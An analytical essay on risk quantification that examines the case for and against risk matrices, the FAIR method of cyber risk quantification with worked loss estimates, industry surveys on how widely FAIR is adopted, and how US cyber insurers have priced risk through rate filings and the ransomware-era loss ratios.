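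The matrix also survived because it helps a group to agree. The ratings usually come from a meeting, which in the oil industry may include the operating company, its contractors and its partners. *What's right with risk matrices?* (Talbot, 2017), written by a security risk practitioner, recommends the matrix for keeping such workshops on track and getting timely results. This is a practitioner's testimony and not a measurement, but it is plausible. It is much less clear what the group has agreed on, because two managers can accept the same word and still have quite different expectations. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues note that people commonly prefer words to numbers for expressing uncertainty, although they interpret phrases such as "very likely" in different ways. Written definitions may not fix this. Thomas and colleagues describe an experiment by Budescu and colleagues in which guidelines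 defined "very likely" as a probability above 0.9, but participants still gave it values from 0.43 to 0.99.

People may also like the matrix because it commits nobody to a figure that others can later show to be wrong, though this is conjecture. A single event can't refute an estimate of 5 per cent, but if a manager gives 5 per cent to each of 40 unrelated risks and ten of them happen in a year, colleagues can see that the estimates were too low. They can't do this with 40 ratings of "medium" unless somebody has defined the word. Sutherland and colleagues mention intelligence analysts who took "serious possibility" to mean anything from odds of 80/20 to 20/80, and they consider such "wiggle room" a greater ethical risk than false precision. This shows that vague words leave room for excuses, but not that anyone chose the matrix for that purpose. Avoiding blame is not among the reasons that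 Crotty and Daniel collected, although few people would volunteer it to an interviewer. A better test would be whether managers resist numbers more when somebody is going to check their past estimates.

### The defence: discussion and screening

Defenders mostly accept the critics' mathematics but argue that the critics misunderstand what the matrix is for. Talbot argues that it sorts a long list of risks so that managers can see which ones need attention. If a risk is in the top ten, it makes little difference whether it is third or fourth. Deciding what to do about it is a separate job that requires information about costs. In his example of a pipe leaking onto a kitchen floor, the risk is low, but paying a plumber is obviously worthwhile.

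Talbot also blames many bad ratings on badly stated risks. "Compromise of sensitive information" could mean espionage by a foreign state or a document emailed to the wrong person, and a single likelihood cannot describe both. He recommends stating the consequence, the asset, the source of the threat and the event, and expects independent teams that do this to reach similar ratings. That is good advice for quantitative methods too. His claim that no tool can reliably rank more than a small fraction of random pairs of risks is less convincing. Even if two estimates of expected annual loss are wrong, their order is probably right when one is a thousand times the other, yet a matrix may give both risks the same colour.

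The screening argument has some support. A matrix that follows Cox's rules guarantees that every red hazard is larger than every green one, and in the blood-infection data the medium risks were larger than the low ones. The bands can also have numerical limits. *Safety Risk Matrices*, guidance from the UK's Ministry of Defence, gives the example of a frequency band for events with a yearly chance between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 at a site, and a severity band of one to ten deaths or the equivalent in injuries. Risks within that cell differ by a factor of no more than 100. But Cox, as quoted by Wolters Kluwer, warns that the belief in matrices as a screening tool is "not necessarily justified", because screening fails if frequency and severity are negatively correlated. All 30 oil-industry matrices also broke at least one of Cox's rules, so few real matrices offer the full guarantee.

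Sutherland's experiments count partly against the defence. People could find a risk on the grid and read its position, which is enough to pick out the red ones. They struggled to compare risks or judge which had fallen further, and a team needs to do both when it decides what to fix first. A matrix labelled from 1 to 5 was about as good for these tasks as a paragraph of text.

Participants in those experiments didn't discuss anything, however, so the results can't test the claim that a matrix improves conversation. The evidence on that claim is weak on both sides because neither of the following sources had a comparison group. Vatanpour and colleagues believe that building a matrix can get staff talking about what might go wrong and how well prepared they are. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute, drawing on more than 11,000 of its own industrial hazard reviews, reports that the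 matrix detracted from brainstorming and did not improve an expert team's judgement. When Bratvold presented the oil-industry survey, practitioners replied that matrices were good for communication despite their flaws. He answered that they lead to "the wrong conversation", according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*.

Crotty and Daniel propose a compromise. An organisation would use a matrix only to sort risks into those it will accept, those it will avoid and those it must reduce. It would then plot the last group on a chart with continuous scales for probability and consequence, drawing each risk as a box whose size shows how uncertain the estimate is. The chart has no bands, so it avoids range compression, and experts can draw the boxes from judgement where records are scarce. None of the 16 practitioners Crotty and Daniel interviewed was using such a chart.

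## FAIR: a quantitative method for companies and how far it spread

Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), the best-known method of cyber risk quantification, has been available to companies as a detailed alternative to the risk matrix for two decades. Jack Jones, a former chief information security officer, developed it in 2005, according to TechTarget's *Using the FAIR model to quantify cyber-risk*, and the non-profit FAIR Institute promotes it.

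Like FIPS 65, FAIR multiplies how often a loss happens by what it costs. But analysts using FAIR break both quantities into parts they can estimate separately, and give ranges instead of the single values the Bureau's teams had to pick.

### How a FAIR analysis works

An analyst starts by describing one event, including who might do what to which asset and what harm would follow. The description needs to be specific, such as "criminals use an employee's stolen password to copy the customer database" rather than "data breach". Teams using FIPS 65 had to consider every file and every kind of harm, whereas a FAIR analyst usually works through a short list of such events.

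The next step is to estimate how often the event causes a loss. This is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that succeed. Suppose the company expects four serious attempts a year and thinks that 5 per cent of them will succeed:

4 attempts per year × 0.05 = 0.2 thefts per year

That is one theft every five years on average. In FAIR, the first number is the threat event frequency and the second is the vulnerability, also called susceptibility. Staff who can't estimate these directly can break them down further. The frequency of attempts depends on how often attackers come across the system and how often they then decide to act. The share that succeed depends on how many attackers are skilled enough to get past the defences.

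Staff have to agree on what counts as an attempt. If they also count automated password guesses, the company may face 4,000 attempts a year, and a success rate of one in 20,000 gives the same 0.2 thefts. An analyst who combined the number of attempts from one definition with the success rate from the other would get an estimate that is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

Then comes the cost. Primary losses follow directly from the theft, such as the bill for investigating it and repairing the systems. Secondary losses come from other people's reactions, as when customers leave, regulators impose fines or victims sue. Some thefts provoke no such reaction, so the analyst estimates how often secondary losses occur as well as how large they are. If every theft costs 500,000 dollars directly, and 40 per cent of thefts also cause secondary losses averaging 2.5 million dollars, then:

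500,000 + 0.4 × 2,500,000 = 1,500,000 dollars per theft

0.2 × 1,500,000 = 300,000 dollars per year

This is the expected annual loss, and a FIPS 65 team could have worked it out too. The ranges add information about bad years. Suppose staff are 90 per cent sure a theft would cost between 135,000 and 5 million dollars. An analyst can fit a lognormal distribution to this range, a lopsided curve with a long tail of expensive events. Half of all thefts then cost less than about 820,000 dollars, but the expensive ones pull the mean up to 1.5 million. One theft in 20 costs more than 5 million, so with 0.2 thefts a year, the yearly chance of one that large is about 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 per cent.

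A computer can then simulate many years in the usual way, with the added step of deciding at random which attempts succeed. In 100,000 simulated years, about 82,000 would have no theft at all and about 1,000 would have one costing more than 5 million dollars. The results form a loss exceedance curve:

| Size of theft | Yearly chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| Any | 18% |
| Over 1 million dollars | 8% |
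| Over 5 million dollars | 1% |
| Over 10 million dollars | 0.2% |

The frequencies are uncertain too. If the company faces two to eight attempts a year and 2 to 10 per cent of them succeed, it can expect between 0.04 and 0.8 thefts a year. At 1.5 million dollars each, the expected annual loss is between 60,000 and 1.2 million dollars. A safeguard that halves the success rate would save between 30,000 and 600,000 dollars a year, so it is clearly worth buying for 20,000 dollars. Whether it is worth 100,000 dollars depends on where in that range the true saving lies, so the company might first pay for a test of how easily an outsider can get in.

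### Hubbard and Seiersen's case for trained estimates

Few companies have enough records to supply these ranges, so most ranges come from people's judgement. Measurement consultant Douglas Hubbard and security executive Richard Seiersen argue in *How to Measure Anything in Cybersecurity Risk* (2016) that judgement is good enough to start with if people train for it.

They count an observation as a measurement if it reduces uncertainty, even if a lot of uncertainty remains. Very small samples can do this. Suppose a company wants to know how long its offices typically take to install an urgent software update, and it checks five offices at random. The chance that all five are slower than the median office is (1/2)^5, or one in 32, and the chance that all five are faster is the same. So there is a 94 per cent chance that the median lies between the fastest and the slowest of the five. Small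 samples work well for routine matters, but they don't help much with estimating the cost of a catastrophic theft, because five ordinary incidents reveal little about the worst one in a thousand.

Hubbard and Seiersen also argue that people usually judge quantitative methods by the wrong standard, because a flawed model may still be better than what the company would otherwise use. Experts who know too little to give a probability also know too little to choose between "unlikely" and "possible" on a matrix. Missing data harm both methods, but only the probability shows how little the experts know.

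The training is meant to correct overconfidence. A calibrated person's 90 per cent ranges contain the right answer about 90 per cent of the time, but the ranges of people without practice miss it far more than one time in ten. Trainees answer batches of general-knowledge questions with ranges, check how many ranges contained the answer, and try again. In one exercise, they choose between winning 1,000 dollars if the answer is inside their range and spinning a wheel that pays the same sum 90 per cent of the time. Anyone who prefers the wheel is less than 90 per cent sure and should widen the range. Hubbard and Seiersen report that most people learn to give calibrated ranges in about half a day.

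Their simplest method requires less work than FAIR. For each risk on the matrix, staff replace the likelihood score with a yearly probability and the severity score with a 90 per cent range in dollars. A spreadsheet then simulates the results. Staff should break an estimate into smaller parts only if they know more about the parts than about the whole.

Unlike answers to trivia questions, most estimates of cyberattacks can't be checked for years, if ever. Suppose the company in the example has no theft for five years. The chance of this is 37 per cent if the true rate is 0.2 thefts a year, and still about 14 per cent if the true rate is twice as high, so the company would still know little about whether its estimate was right. It can learn faster by checking many risks together, but somebody has to keep the old estimates and compare them with what happened. A calibrated person can also give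 ranges too wide to be useful. The range of 135,000 to 5 million dollars already spans a factor of 37.

### Evidence on accuracy and decisions

FAIR's supporters do not promise exact answers. *Precise cyber modelling 'a pipe dream', expert says*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that Jones told banks to "get over this notion of precision" and aim for accuracy. A range of $135,000 to $5 million is accurate if the actual cost falls inside it, while a forecast of $1,487,212 is precise but almost certainly wrong. Some potential users doubt they can get even accuracy. Another Risk.net article, *Modelling cyber risk*, describes FAIR as the approach banks most commonly use to quantify cyber threats, and quotes Rohan Amin, chief information security officer at JP Morgan, who called attempts to model a bank's loss from a particular event "at best, a guess".

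*SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Woods and Böhme, 2021) is the best review of the underlying evidence. It classifies empirical studies of cyber harm and finds that neither typical nor extreme losses from cyber incidents are exceptional. This supports the case for quantification by weakening the claim that computer security is too unusual for the methods used on other business risks. But it also finds that researchers dispute whether data breaches are becoming more frequent, and that stock markets now react less severely to incidents than they used to. An analyst relying on older studies would therefore probably overestimate the cost of reputational damage.

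Woods and Böhme also describe how simple comparisons can mislead anyone estimating the effect of a safeguard. Companies that spend more on security or install more updates can appear to suffer more break-ins, probably because companies with more to steal attract more attackers and also spend more on defence. Once researchers account for the threat and each company's exposure, better security does help to explain who gets broken into. This matters for FAIR because its main practical use is to compare safeguards. In the example, the company needs to know whether a new access system would cut the success rate from 5 per cent to 2.5, and raw industry figures could wrongly suggest that the system would raise it.

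Better figures would require companies to pool their data. *Mind the Gap*, by Reynolds, Scheffler and colleagues, explains that estimating a company's exposure requires industry-wide data on security, incidents and losses, which companies have considered too sensitive to share. The paper proposes cryptographic methods that calculate totals for a group of companies without revealing any one company's figures. Insurers can also learn from their customers' claims, and they have built their own models.

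None of this shows whether FAIR's forecasts come true. The obvious test would be to compare many companies' estimates with what later happened, but FAIR contains no procedure for doing so, as Resilience's company blog post *Frequency modeling alone can't validate a FAIR estimate* points out. An analyst can follow every step correctly and still get a wrong answer without the method revealing the error. Verendel had made a similar complaint about earlier security models. Bobrow's policy paper *Quantifying Risk* (2021) called on the US government to run an open challenge to demonstrate that quantitative models can improve security, which suggests that a convincing demonstration was still missing.

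The FAIR Institute has published some evidence on results, though it comes from users' opinions. For its *2025 State of Cyber Risk Management* (2025), people who work in cyber risk management chose up to three business benefits that this work had most helped to bring about. The table compares all respondents with those who expressed risk in money and those who called themselves "very successful" with FAIR.

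| Benefit, 2025 survey | All respondents | Those who express risk in money | "Very successful" with FAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater risk reduction | 40% | 41% | 54% |
| Credibility or trust of the security team | 56% | 53% | 77% |
| Better spending or budget justification | 58% | 59% | 65% |

The first two columns are almost the same, and the Institute acknowledged that putting risk in financial terms did not appear to change results much by itself. It credited FAIR with the higher figures in the last column. A simpler explanation is that people who call a project very successful are likely to say it brought benefits, whatever the project was. A proper comparison would include everyone who tried FAIR, or would compare those who were very successful with FAIR to people who were very successful with something else.

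Most of the advantage had also disappeared a year later. In the FAIR Institute's *2026 State of Cyber Risk Management Report* (2026), the very successful users were still ahead on risk reduction, by 52 per cent to 35 per cent, but they were level with everyone else on spending, at 29 per cent, and slightly behind on the credibility of the security team, at 29 per cent against 34 per cent. The categories differ a little between the two years, but the evidence that FAIR improves decisions is still weak, though there is also little evidence that it makes them worse. A company might reasonably use it just because it forces staff to say what event they are worried about.

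### What the surveys counted

Several organisations have asked companies whether they quantify cyber risk. The share that said yes ranges from about one in seven to one in two, mostly because the organisations asked different questions.

One of the earlier surveys, the *2019 Global Cyber Risk Perception Survey* by the insurance broker Marsh and Microsoft, asked business leaders how their organisation measured or expressed its exposure to cyber risk. The share who chose "any quantitative method" rose from 17 per cent in 2017 to 30 per cent in 2019, with about 1,300 answers each year. The share with no formal approach fell from 34 per cent to 26 per cent. In both years, around four in ten chose a qualitative method, such as high, medium and low ratings or traffic lights.

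A single calculation would be enough to count as "any quantitative method". When Marsh and Microsoft asked organisations what they had done in the past one to two years, fewer than 30 per cent said they had modelled possible losses from cyberattacks. The respondents included Marsh's clients, which probably tilted the sample towards companies that already thought about insurance.

The accounting and consulting firm PwC runs a larger survey every year. In the 2021 edition, PwC found that 17 per cent of cyber managers had quantified their risks. The security firm Istari, summarising a PwC report on the subject, gives the same figure, adds that another 17 per cent planned to start, and calls FAIR's users a "tiny minority". The 2019 figure was higher, at 30 per cent, but the two surveys had different respondents and questions, so the difference does not show that companies gave up quantification.

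PwC later changed its question to ask how much companies quantified. PwC's *Bridging the gaps to cyber resilience*, based on a survey from May to July 2024, reported that only 15 per cent were measuring the financial impact of cyber risks "to a significant extent". A year later, a press release, PwC's *AI emerges as the top cybersecurity investment priority for companies* (2025), announced that half of companies were doing so "to a significant or large extent", up from 44 per cent. Both the 15 and the 44 per cent describe 2024. The complete answers are in PwC's *New world, new rules*, and come from about 2,600 security leaders, executives and board members each year:

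| Extent of measuring financial impact | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | 15% | 16% |
| Large | 29% | 34% |
| Moderate | 29% | 27% |
| Limited | 17% | 15% |
| None, but planned within two years | 6% | 4% |
| None, and no plans | 2% | 2% |

The 44 per cent is the sum of the top two rows for 2024, 15 and 29. On a like-for-like basis, quantification rose in a year from 15 to 16 per cent on the narrower measure, or from 44 to 50 per cent on the broader one. Comparing the 15 per cent in the first report with the half in the second would wrongly suggest that it had more than tripled. With samples of this size, the one-point rise could easily be chance. The six-point rise is too large to be chance, although a different mix of respondents might explain some of it.

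Nearly all the growth was in the "large" category, which is hard to interpret because of the survey's wording. PwC's example for "significant" was extensive quantification with automation and reports to executives. Its example for "large" was "established use of cyber risk methods", which a company with a well-run risk matrix might think it had. The example for "limited" was a qualitative assessment. So the half of companies in the headline may include some that never calculate a probability, and the 16 per cent is the safer figure for companies that quantify routinely. PwC's *Global Digital Trust Insights* puts the "significant" group somewhat higher in banking and capital markets, at 21 per cent.

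The newest edition, PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), surveyed 3,934 leaders between May and July 2026. One question was which measures best show whether a security strategy is reducing risk. *Recovery And Insurability* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of chief executives and board members put financial exposure or value at risk among their top five, compared with 38 per cent of security leaders. More of that first group, 50 per cent, chose compliance audits. These answers show which measures people would like to see, but their companies may not calculate them.

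The only recent percentages for the use of FAIR itself come from the FAIR Institute's surveys. In 2025, 24 per cent of 402 respondents said their organisation used FAIR and 22 per cent said it planned to. In April 2026, the figures were 27 and 31 per cent of 400 respondents. The FAIR Institute presents this as a rise from 46 to 58 per cent in companies "using or planning to use" FAIR, but most of the rise is in plans. Actual use rose by three percentage points, which could be due to chance in samples of this size.

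Plans to adopt FAIR have so far been a poor guide to its use. If every organisation that planned to adopt it in 2025 had done so by the following spring, about 46 per cent would have been using it, far more than the 27 per cent that were. This is only a rough check, because the two samples contain different people and some plans take longer than a year.

The sample also favours FAIR. The FAIR Institute accepted only people at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and excluded anyone whose organisation had no ability to manage cyber risk. Respondents had to have a say in buying technology and had to agree, in a test question, that the main purpose of a cyber risk assessment is to evaluate the likelihood and impact of losses. *Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (2018) examined how practitioners described risks in online posts and concluded that they did not use a concept centred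 on likelihood and impact. Some would rate the risk of a software flaw as "medium" without saying what might happen because of it. The Institute's test question could have excluded people who think this way.

The sponsors, GuidePoint Security and SAFE, also had an interest in the results. GuidePoint sells security advice, and SAFE sells software for cyber risk quantification and describes itself as the Institute's founder. Some of the comparisons between years are also doubtful. The share of respondents who rated their risk management as very mature fell from 43 per cent to 11 per cent in about ten months, which more likely reflects a different sample than a real decline. A table in the 2026 report that relates automation to business benefits has the same ten percentages as the table in the 2025 report, and a new survey would be very unlikely to reproduce all ten.

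Marsh and PwC also have commercial interests, since Marsh sells insurance and PwC sells advice on quantification. All of these organisations benefit if companies believe that quantification is growing but most of them still need help with it. Their figures may still be accurate, but these interests are a reason to check the exact questions asked before relying on the headlines.

### The obstacles that companies report

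In the 2025 survey, 99 per cent of respondents had heard of FAIR but only 24 per cent used it, so lack of awareness can't explain why more large companies don't use it.

The reasons companies give depend on the question. PwC asked specifically about quantification, and 44 per cent named problems with data as a top challenge. (This is separate from the 44 per cent who were quantifying.) Companies were also unsure what to include in the analysis, did not trust the results and worried about the legal consequences. A written estimate that a theft was likely could be awkward in court if the company had decided not to pay for protection.

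The FAIR Institute asked about the difficulties of managing cyber risk in general, and its respondents mostly blamed other people in the organisation:

| Difficulty | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poor communication between departments | 37% | 46% |
| Resistance from colleagues or stakeholders | 34% | 21% |
| Lack of commitment from executives | 33% | 16% |
| Lack of reliable data on threats | 19% | 28% |
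| Lack of data on suppliers' security | 15% | 21% |

In 2026, respondents could also choose gaps between security teams, such as those that manage risk, monitor threats and fix software flaws, and 33 per cent did. In 2025, 26 per cent of those with less mature programmes and 17 per cent of the others said that risk management was poorly integrated with the company's overall strategy. Only 10 per cent cited insufficient resources, and only 9 per cent cited inadequate skills among analysts.

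A FAIR analysis is harder when teams work separately, because it needs figures from several of them. In the password example, the people who monitor the network supply the number of attempts, those who test the defences supply the success rate, and lawyers, accountants and customer service supply the costs. Somebody has to persuade all of them to take part, whereas a risk matrix can be filled in at a single meeting.

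These answers partly support both explanations for the lack of numbers. Poor data are a real obstacle, and the FAIR Institute's respondents mentioned them more often in 2026 than in 2025. But some companies also seem to neglect data they could get. In the 2026 survey, 57 per cent regularly used records of how they had responded to incidents, while only 16 per cent used data on losses. A company that knows what happened in an incident could usually find out what it cost. The surveys probably understate the role of incentives, because respondents choose from lists that others wrote.

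### Limits that nobody measures against

In the FAIR Institute's 2026 sample, 97 per cent of organisations had defined their risk appetite and tolerance, and 89 per cent had board approval for them, but only 27 per cent used FAIR. Some of the others may use another quantitative method, so the 2025 figures are a better comparison. That year, 99 per cent had defined a limit, but only 31 per cent relied mainly on quantitative methods. At least two-thirds of the organisations therefore had a limit but mostly judged their risks against it in words.

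In 2025, boards had approved the limits at 90 per cent of organisations but used information about cyber risk at only 45 per cent. So at least 45 per cent of organisations had a board that approved a limit without using the information that would show whether the company was within it. By 2026, the share of boards using such information had risen to 63 per cent.

Setting a risk limit is much easier than measuring risk against it. A board can agree in an afternoon that it has a "low" appetite for cyber risk. It takes months of work across several departments to find out whether the yearly chance of losing 5 million dollars is 1 per cent or 4 per cent, and the answer may be unwelcome. An AI developer could likewise publish a risk threshold, even a numerical one, without a usable estimate of the risk to compare with it.

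### Whether uptake is still slow

The uptake of FAIR can still be described as slow. Twenty-one years after Jones developed it, about a quarter of organisations in a favourable sample use it, and the share among companies of all sizes is probably much lower. Quantification as an established routine has also spread slowly, with about one in six companies in PwC's 2025 survey claiming to have it.

The description is less accurate if it means that companies avoid numbers altogether. Marsh and Microsoft recorded a large increase in their use between 2017 and 2019, and by 2025 only 6 per cent of PwC's respondents said they did not measure the financial impact of cyber risk at all. Many companies now estimate some losses in money and still use ratings for the rest, as some of Crotty and Daniel's finance firms did.

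## How cyber insurers have priced risk

An insurer that covers a cyber risk has to set a price for it, while a company can just rate the risk "medium". In the United States, the insurer may also have to justify that price. State laws forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and insurers in the "admitted" part of the market file their policies and pricing formulas with state officials, where anyone can read them. Soo Hoo had expected insurers to build up the tables of claims that computer security lacked, and the filings show how insurers set prices before they had those tables.

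### What the rate filings contain

*Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California from 2007 to 2017. Many were incomplete, but 69 contained a distinct rate schedule, the tables and formula used to calculate a premium from facts about a customer.

Nineteen of the schedules used flat rates, which ignore the customer's size and security, although four of these distinguished between broad groups of hazard. Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, a set of slides from an earlier stage of the project, give an example aimed at small businesses. The insurer put the yearly chance of a computer attack at 0.20 per cent and the cost at 49,800 dollars, and kept 35 per cent of the premium for itself:

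0.0020 × 49,800 = 99.60 dollars expected loss

99.60 / 0.65 = 153 dollars premium

The other 50 schedules started from a base rate, which typically rose with the customer's revenue or assets, and multiplied it by factors based on details such as industry and past claims. In 39 of them, some factors depended on the customer's security. One California insurer asked whether the customer had a written security policy and reviewed it at least once a year. If both answers were yes, the underwriter chose a multiplier between 0.80 and 0.90. If both were no, the underwriter chose one between 1.10 and 1.20. A customer could therefore cut its premium by up to a third by writing a policy and reviewing it every year. Romanosky and colleagues found that questionnaires generally asked whether such policies existed, not what they contained. Only one questionnaire asked how much the customer spent on security.

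In 56 of the filings, insurers explained to the regulator where their figures came from. Some used outside data. One took its frequencies from two surveys, including a 2011 survey of computer crime, and some of its costs from a 2003 business journal. Others relied on their underwriters' judgement or simply chose figures they believed were appropriate. Several borrowed from other kinds of insurance. One used ten years of trends in fiduciary liability, which covers people who manage money for others, because the policies had similar limits and the insurer expected claims to develop similarly. Another said it had had no cyber claims in three years.

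Many insurers also looked at what their competitors charged. In the slides, Romanosky and colleagues translate this as "We're using someone else's guess." Insurance professionals told them that the practice was common and appropriate. A newcomer can learn from a rival's prices if the rival has paid claims, but it learns nothing if the rival copied its prices too.

Insurers used numbers despite poor data because they could not sell a policy without a price. This is some evidence that incentives decide whether people quantify risk. It also suggests that the numbers people produce when they have to may be unreliable.

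### One premium worked through

*Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts* (Panda, Woods and colleagues, 2019) brings together the figures needed to check a cyber insurance premium. In an analysis of more than 12,000 cyber events, firms in the information sector had a yearly data-breach frequency of about 0.015 and a median loss of $170,000. One insurer's filing sets a premium of $3,630 for $1 million of cover for such a firm with revenue of $40 million.

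0.015 × 170,000 = 2,550 dollars

This is 70 per cent of the premium, which seems to leave the insurer 30 per cent for expenses and profit. But an expected loss needs the average cost of a breach, and the median is only the cost of the middle one. Suppose that nine breaches in ten cost 170,000 dollars and the tenth costs 5 million. The median is still 170,000, but the average is 653,000. The insurer stops paying at 1 million, so its own average payment is 253,000 dollars:

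0.015 × 253,000 = 3,795 dollars

The insurer now loses money before it has paid its staff. (This ignores the deductible, the first part of a loss, which the customer pays.)

The gap between the median and the average can be much wider than in this example. *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution* (Woods, Moore and Simpson, 2021) cites a study of 921 incidents with a median cost of 250,000 dollars and an average of 7.84 million, 31 times as much. This does not prove that the insurer charged too little, because large companies' losses are more likely to get into such datasets, the frequency of 0.015 lumps together firms of every size, and the insurer may have used quite different estimates. But an analyst could use the published figures to show that this policy was either comfortably profitable or a mistake, depending on how they treated the tail losses.

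The same insurer's filing allowed discounts of up to 25 per cent for security, about 900 dollars in this case, and left the amount to the underwriter. Panda and colleagues interviewed nine British underwriters about how they checked what applicants told them. Eight used forms that applicants filled in and seven telephoned applicants, but only three used external audits and one inspected the site. Informal quotes for a security audit ran from 5,000 to 100,000 dollars. Even the cheapest would cost more than this customer's whole premium, so the insurer is better off guessing how secure the customer is than paying for an audit.

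*The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (Nurse, Axon and colleagues, 2020) reports similar findings from a focus group of 12 UK-based insurance professionals. Insurers could meet a large client's security chief and ask for detailed reports, but a small business might go elsewhere if the form was too long. The forms could also be misleading, since a company that tested its defences more often than every quarter might have to answer "no" when asked whether it tested them quarterly. One participant said that "the unquantifiable stuff is at least as important as the quantifiable stuff", such as how a security chief handled an interview. Participants also said that insurers wanted the business, so they would often accept a customer and add protective conditions unless the risk was clearly unacceptable. One focus group can't show how common these practices are, but the filings and the interviews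 by Panda and colleagues are consistent with its findings.

### What prices imply about losses

Woods and colleagues tried to work backwards from premiums to the losses that insurers expected. One of the schedules they studied shows how this is possible. It charges a retailer with revenue of 50 million dollars 4,964 dollars a year for 1 million dollars of cover with a deductible of 25,000. Raising the limit to 2 million multiplies the premium by 1.132, which adds 655 dollars. If the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay, then

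655 / 1,000,000 = 0.066 per cent

is the average yearly chance that a loss reaches any given point in the second million, or about one in 1,500. The deductible gives a second estimate. A retailer that chose a deductible of 10,000 dollars would pay 261 dollars more for an extra 15,000 dollars of cover, which implies a chance of about 1.7 per cent that a loss reaches that range. These are two points on a loss exceedance curve, and a schedule with many limits and deductibles supplies many more.

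The researchers fitted several standard curves to each of 26 California schedules, using 6,828 prices in total. The type of curve that fit best overall still missed the actual prices by 22 per cent on average. The researchers then averaged the best curve from each schedule. Under the combined curve, the retailer has a 2.3 per cent chance each year of a liability loss between $100,000 and $10 million.

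It also gives an expected loss of 428,000 dollars a year, which is hard to believe for a business of this size. More than half of that figure comes from a single schedule. Its best-fitting curve has such a long tail that it implies an expected loss of 6.3 million dollars, while the curves for the 16 schedules of the most common type average about 51,000. The same curve accounts for 99.2 per cent of the chance of losing over 100 million dollars. The prices cannot show whether it is right, because only one insurer offered a limit above 50 million dollars. The researchers acknowledge that they were extrapolating beyond the limits.

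Insurers also disagreed about ordinary losses. Their base premiums for cyber liability ranged from $1,196 to $21,084, although some of this range reflects differences in what the policies covered. Fourteen of them also sold cover for ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. They charged an average of $843 for it, compared with $7,211 for liability.

### Ransomware and the loss ratio

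The newest of those schedules dates from December 2018, the end of a calm period. Insurers judge a year by the loss ratio, which is claims as a share of premiums earned. The US ratio for cyber insurance was roughly 35 per cent in 2018. Then ransomware attacks grew more frequent and more expensive, and in 2020 the pandemic sent employees home to work with weaker security.

The premiums and policy counts up to 2024 in the table below cover US-based insurers and come from the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) by NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. The loss ratios up to 2021 are approximate because compilations of insurers' accounts differ by several points.

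| Year | Premiums, billion dollars | Policies, million | Premium per policy, dollars | Loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2.25 | 3.31 | 680 | about 45% |
| 2020 | 2.75 | 4.02 | 690 | about 67% |
| 2021 | 4.83 | 3.75 | 1,290 | about 66% |
| 2022 | 7.26 | 3.91 | 1,860 | 40–50% |
| 2023 | 7.25 | 4.37 | 1,660 | 40–50% |
| 2024 | 7.08 | 4.37 | 1,620 | 49% |
| 2025 | 7.5 | – | – | 53% |

The range for 2022 and 2023 is from the American Academy of Actuaries, and the last two ratios are from the ratings agency AM Best. Premium per policy is only a rough guide to price, because more than half of the policies in 2024 were cheap additions to other insurance and customers may have changed how much cover they bought. But premium per policy almost tripled between 2020 and 2022, which only steep price rises can plausibly explain.

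The US Congress's audit office, GAO (2021), reported that insurers had also lowered their coverage limits for sectors such as healthcare and education. In a survey of brokers it cited, more than half of clients had faced price rises of 10 to 30 per cent in late 2020. The number of policies fell by 7 per cent in 2021.

At the same time, insurers began to require particular safeguards, including tested backups, which let a victim restore its files without paying a ransom, and multifactor authentication, which asks for proof of identity beyond a password. Both requirements were fairly new. Romanosky and colleagues had found that questionnaires seldom mentioned two-factor authentication, and the insurers in Nurse's focus group listed backups among the things they wanted to know more about. According to *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026), insurers now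 often set minimum security standards before they will offer a policy.

An insurer can make a rule like this without estimating any probability, just by noticing that customers without backups keep making expensive claims. Better models seem to have come later, where they came at all, since Pain and Romanosky find that most insurers still struggle to assess cyber risk accurately. Insurers can't see much of their clients' systems, and the threats change quickly.

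Higher premiums did most to restore the loss ratio. In 2020, claims came to about 67 per cent of an average premium of 690 dollars, or 460 dollars per policy. Even if the loss ratio in 2022 was only 40 per cent, claims that year would have been about 740 dollars per policy, so the ratio fell because premiums rose faster than claims. This calculation is rough because insurers earn a premium over the months after they sell the policy, but the gap is too large for that to reverse the result. The safeguards may well have prevented a worse rise in claims, but none of these sources separates their effect from that of changes in criminals' behaviour.

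Much of the business also moved out of regulators' view. Admitted insurers, which must file their rates, collected 73 per cent of US-based insurers' premiums in 2019 but 39 per cent in 2024. The rest went to "surplus lines" insurers, which are exempt from some state restrictions. The old filings are still the best public evidence of how insurers set prices, but they cover a shrinking part of the market.

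### Falling prices since 2022

High prices attracted competitors. NAIC cites an estimate by the broker Howden that cyber insurance rates worldwide had fallen by 22 per cent from their peak in mid-2022. US prices fell for the eighth quarter in a row in the first quarter of 2026, according to AM Best's figures in Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026).

The loss ratio rose by 4.3 points to 53 per cent in 2025, exceeding 50 for the first time since the ransomware surge. A price cut of 8 per cent with no change in claims would have been enough to cause this, but claims are changing too. Claims for harm to third parties, such as lawsuits by customers whose data was stolen, are rising by 30 per cent and take longer to settle, so the final cost of recent policies is uncertain. AM Best's analyst Christopher Graham told Reinsurance News that the ransomware surge had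 raised prices immediately, while this time the decline in prices was "even accelerating".

Ratings agencies disagree about how fast the US cyber insurance market is growing. Fitch found that premiums grew by nearly 11 per cent in 2025, according to Asia Insurance Post's *U.S. cyber insurance market bounces back, raises underwriting risk* (2026). AM Best's premium total rose from 7.1 to 7.5 billion dollars, but Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Insurance Loss Ratios Rise as Pricing Cuts Erode Premium Growth* (2026) attributes most of that increase to one insurer, which moved existing business to the US from an offshore company. Both agencies say cyber insurance is still profitable.

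Cyber insurance premiums depend on competition and the amount of money available to insurers as well as on risk, so they are not a direct measure of probability. Prices fell by about a fifth after 2022, yet the number of claims that US insurers reported rose by almost 40 per cent in 2024, to nearly 50,000.

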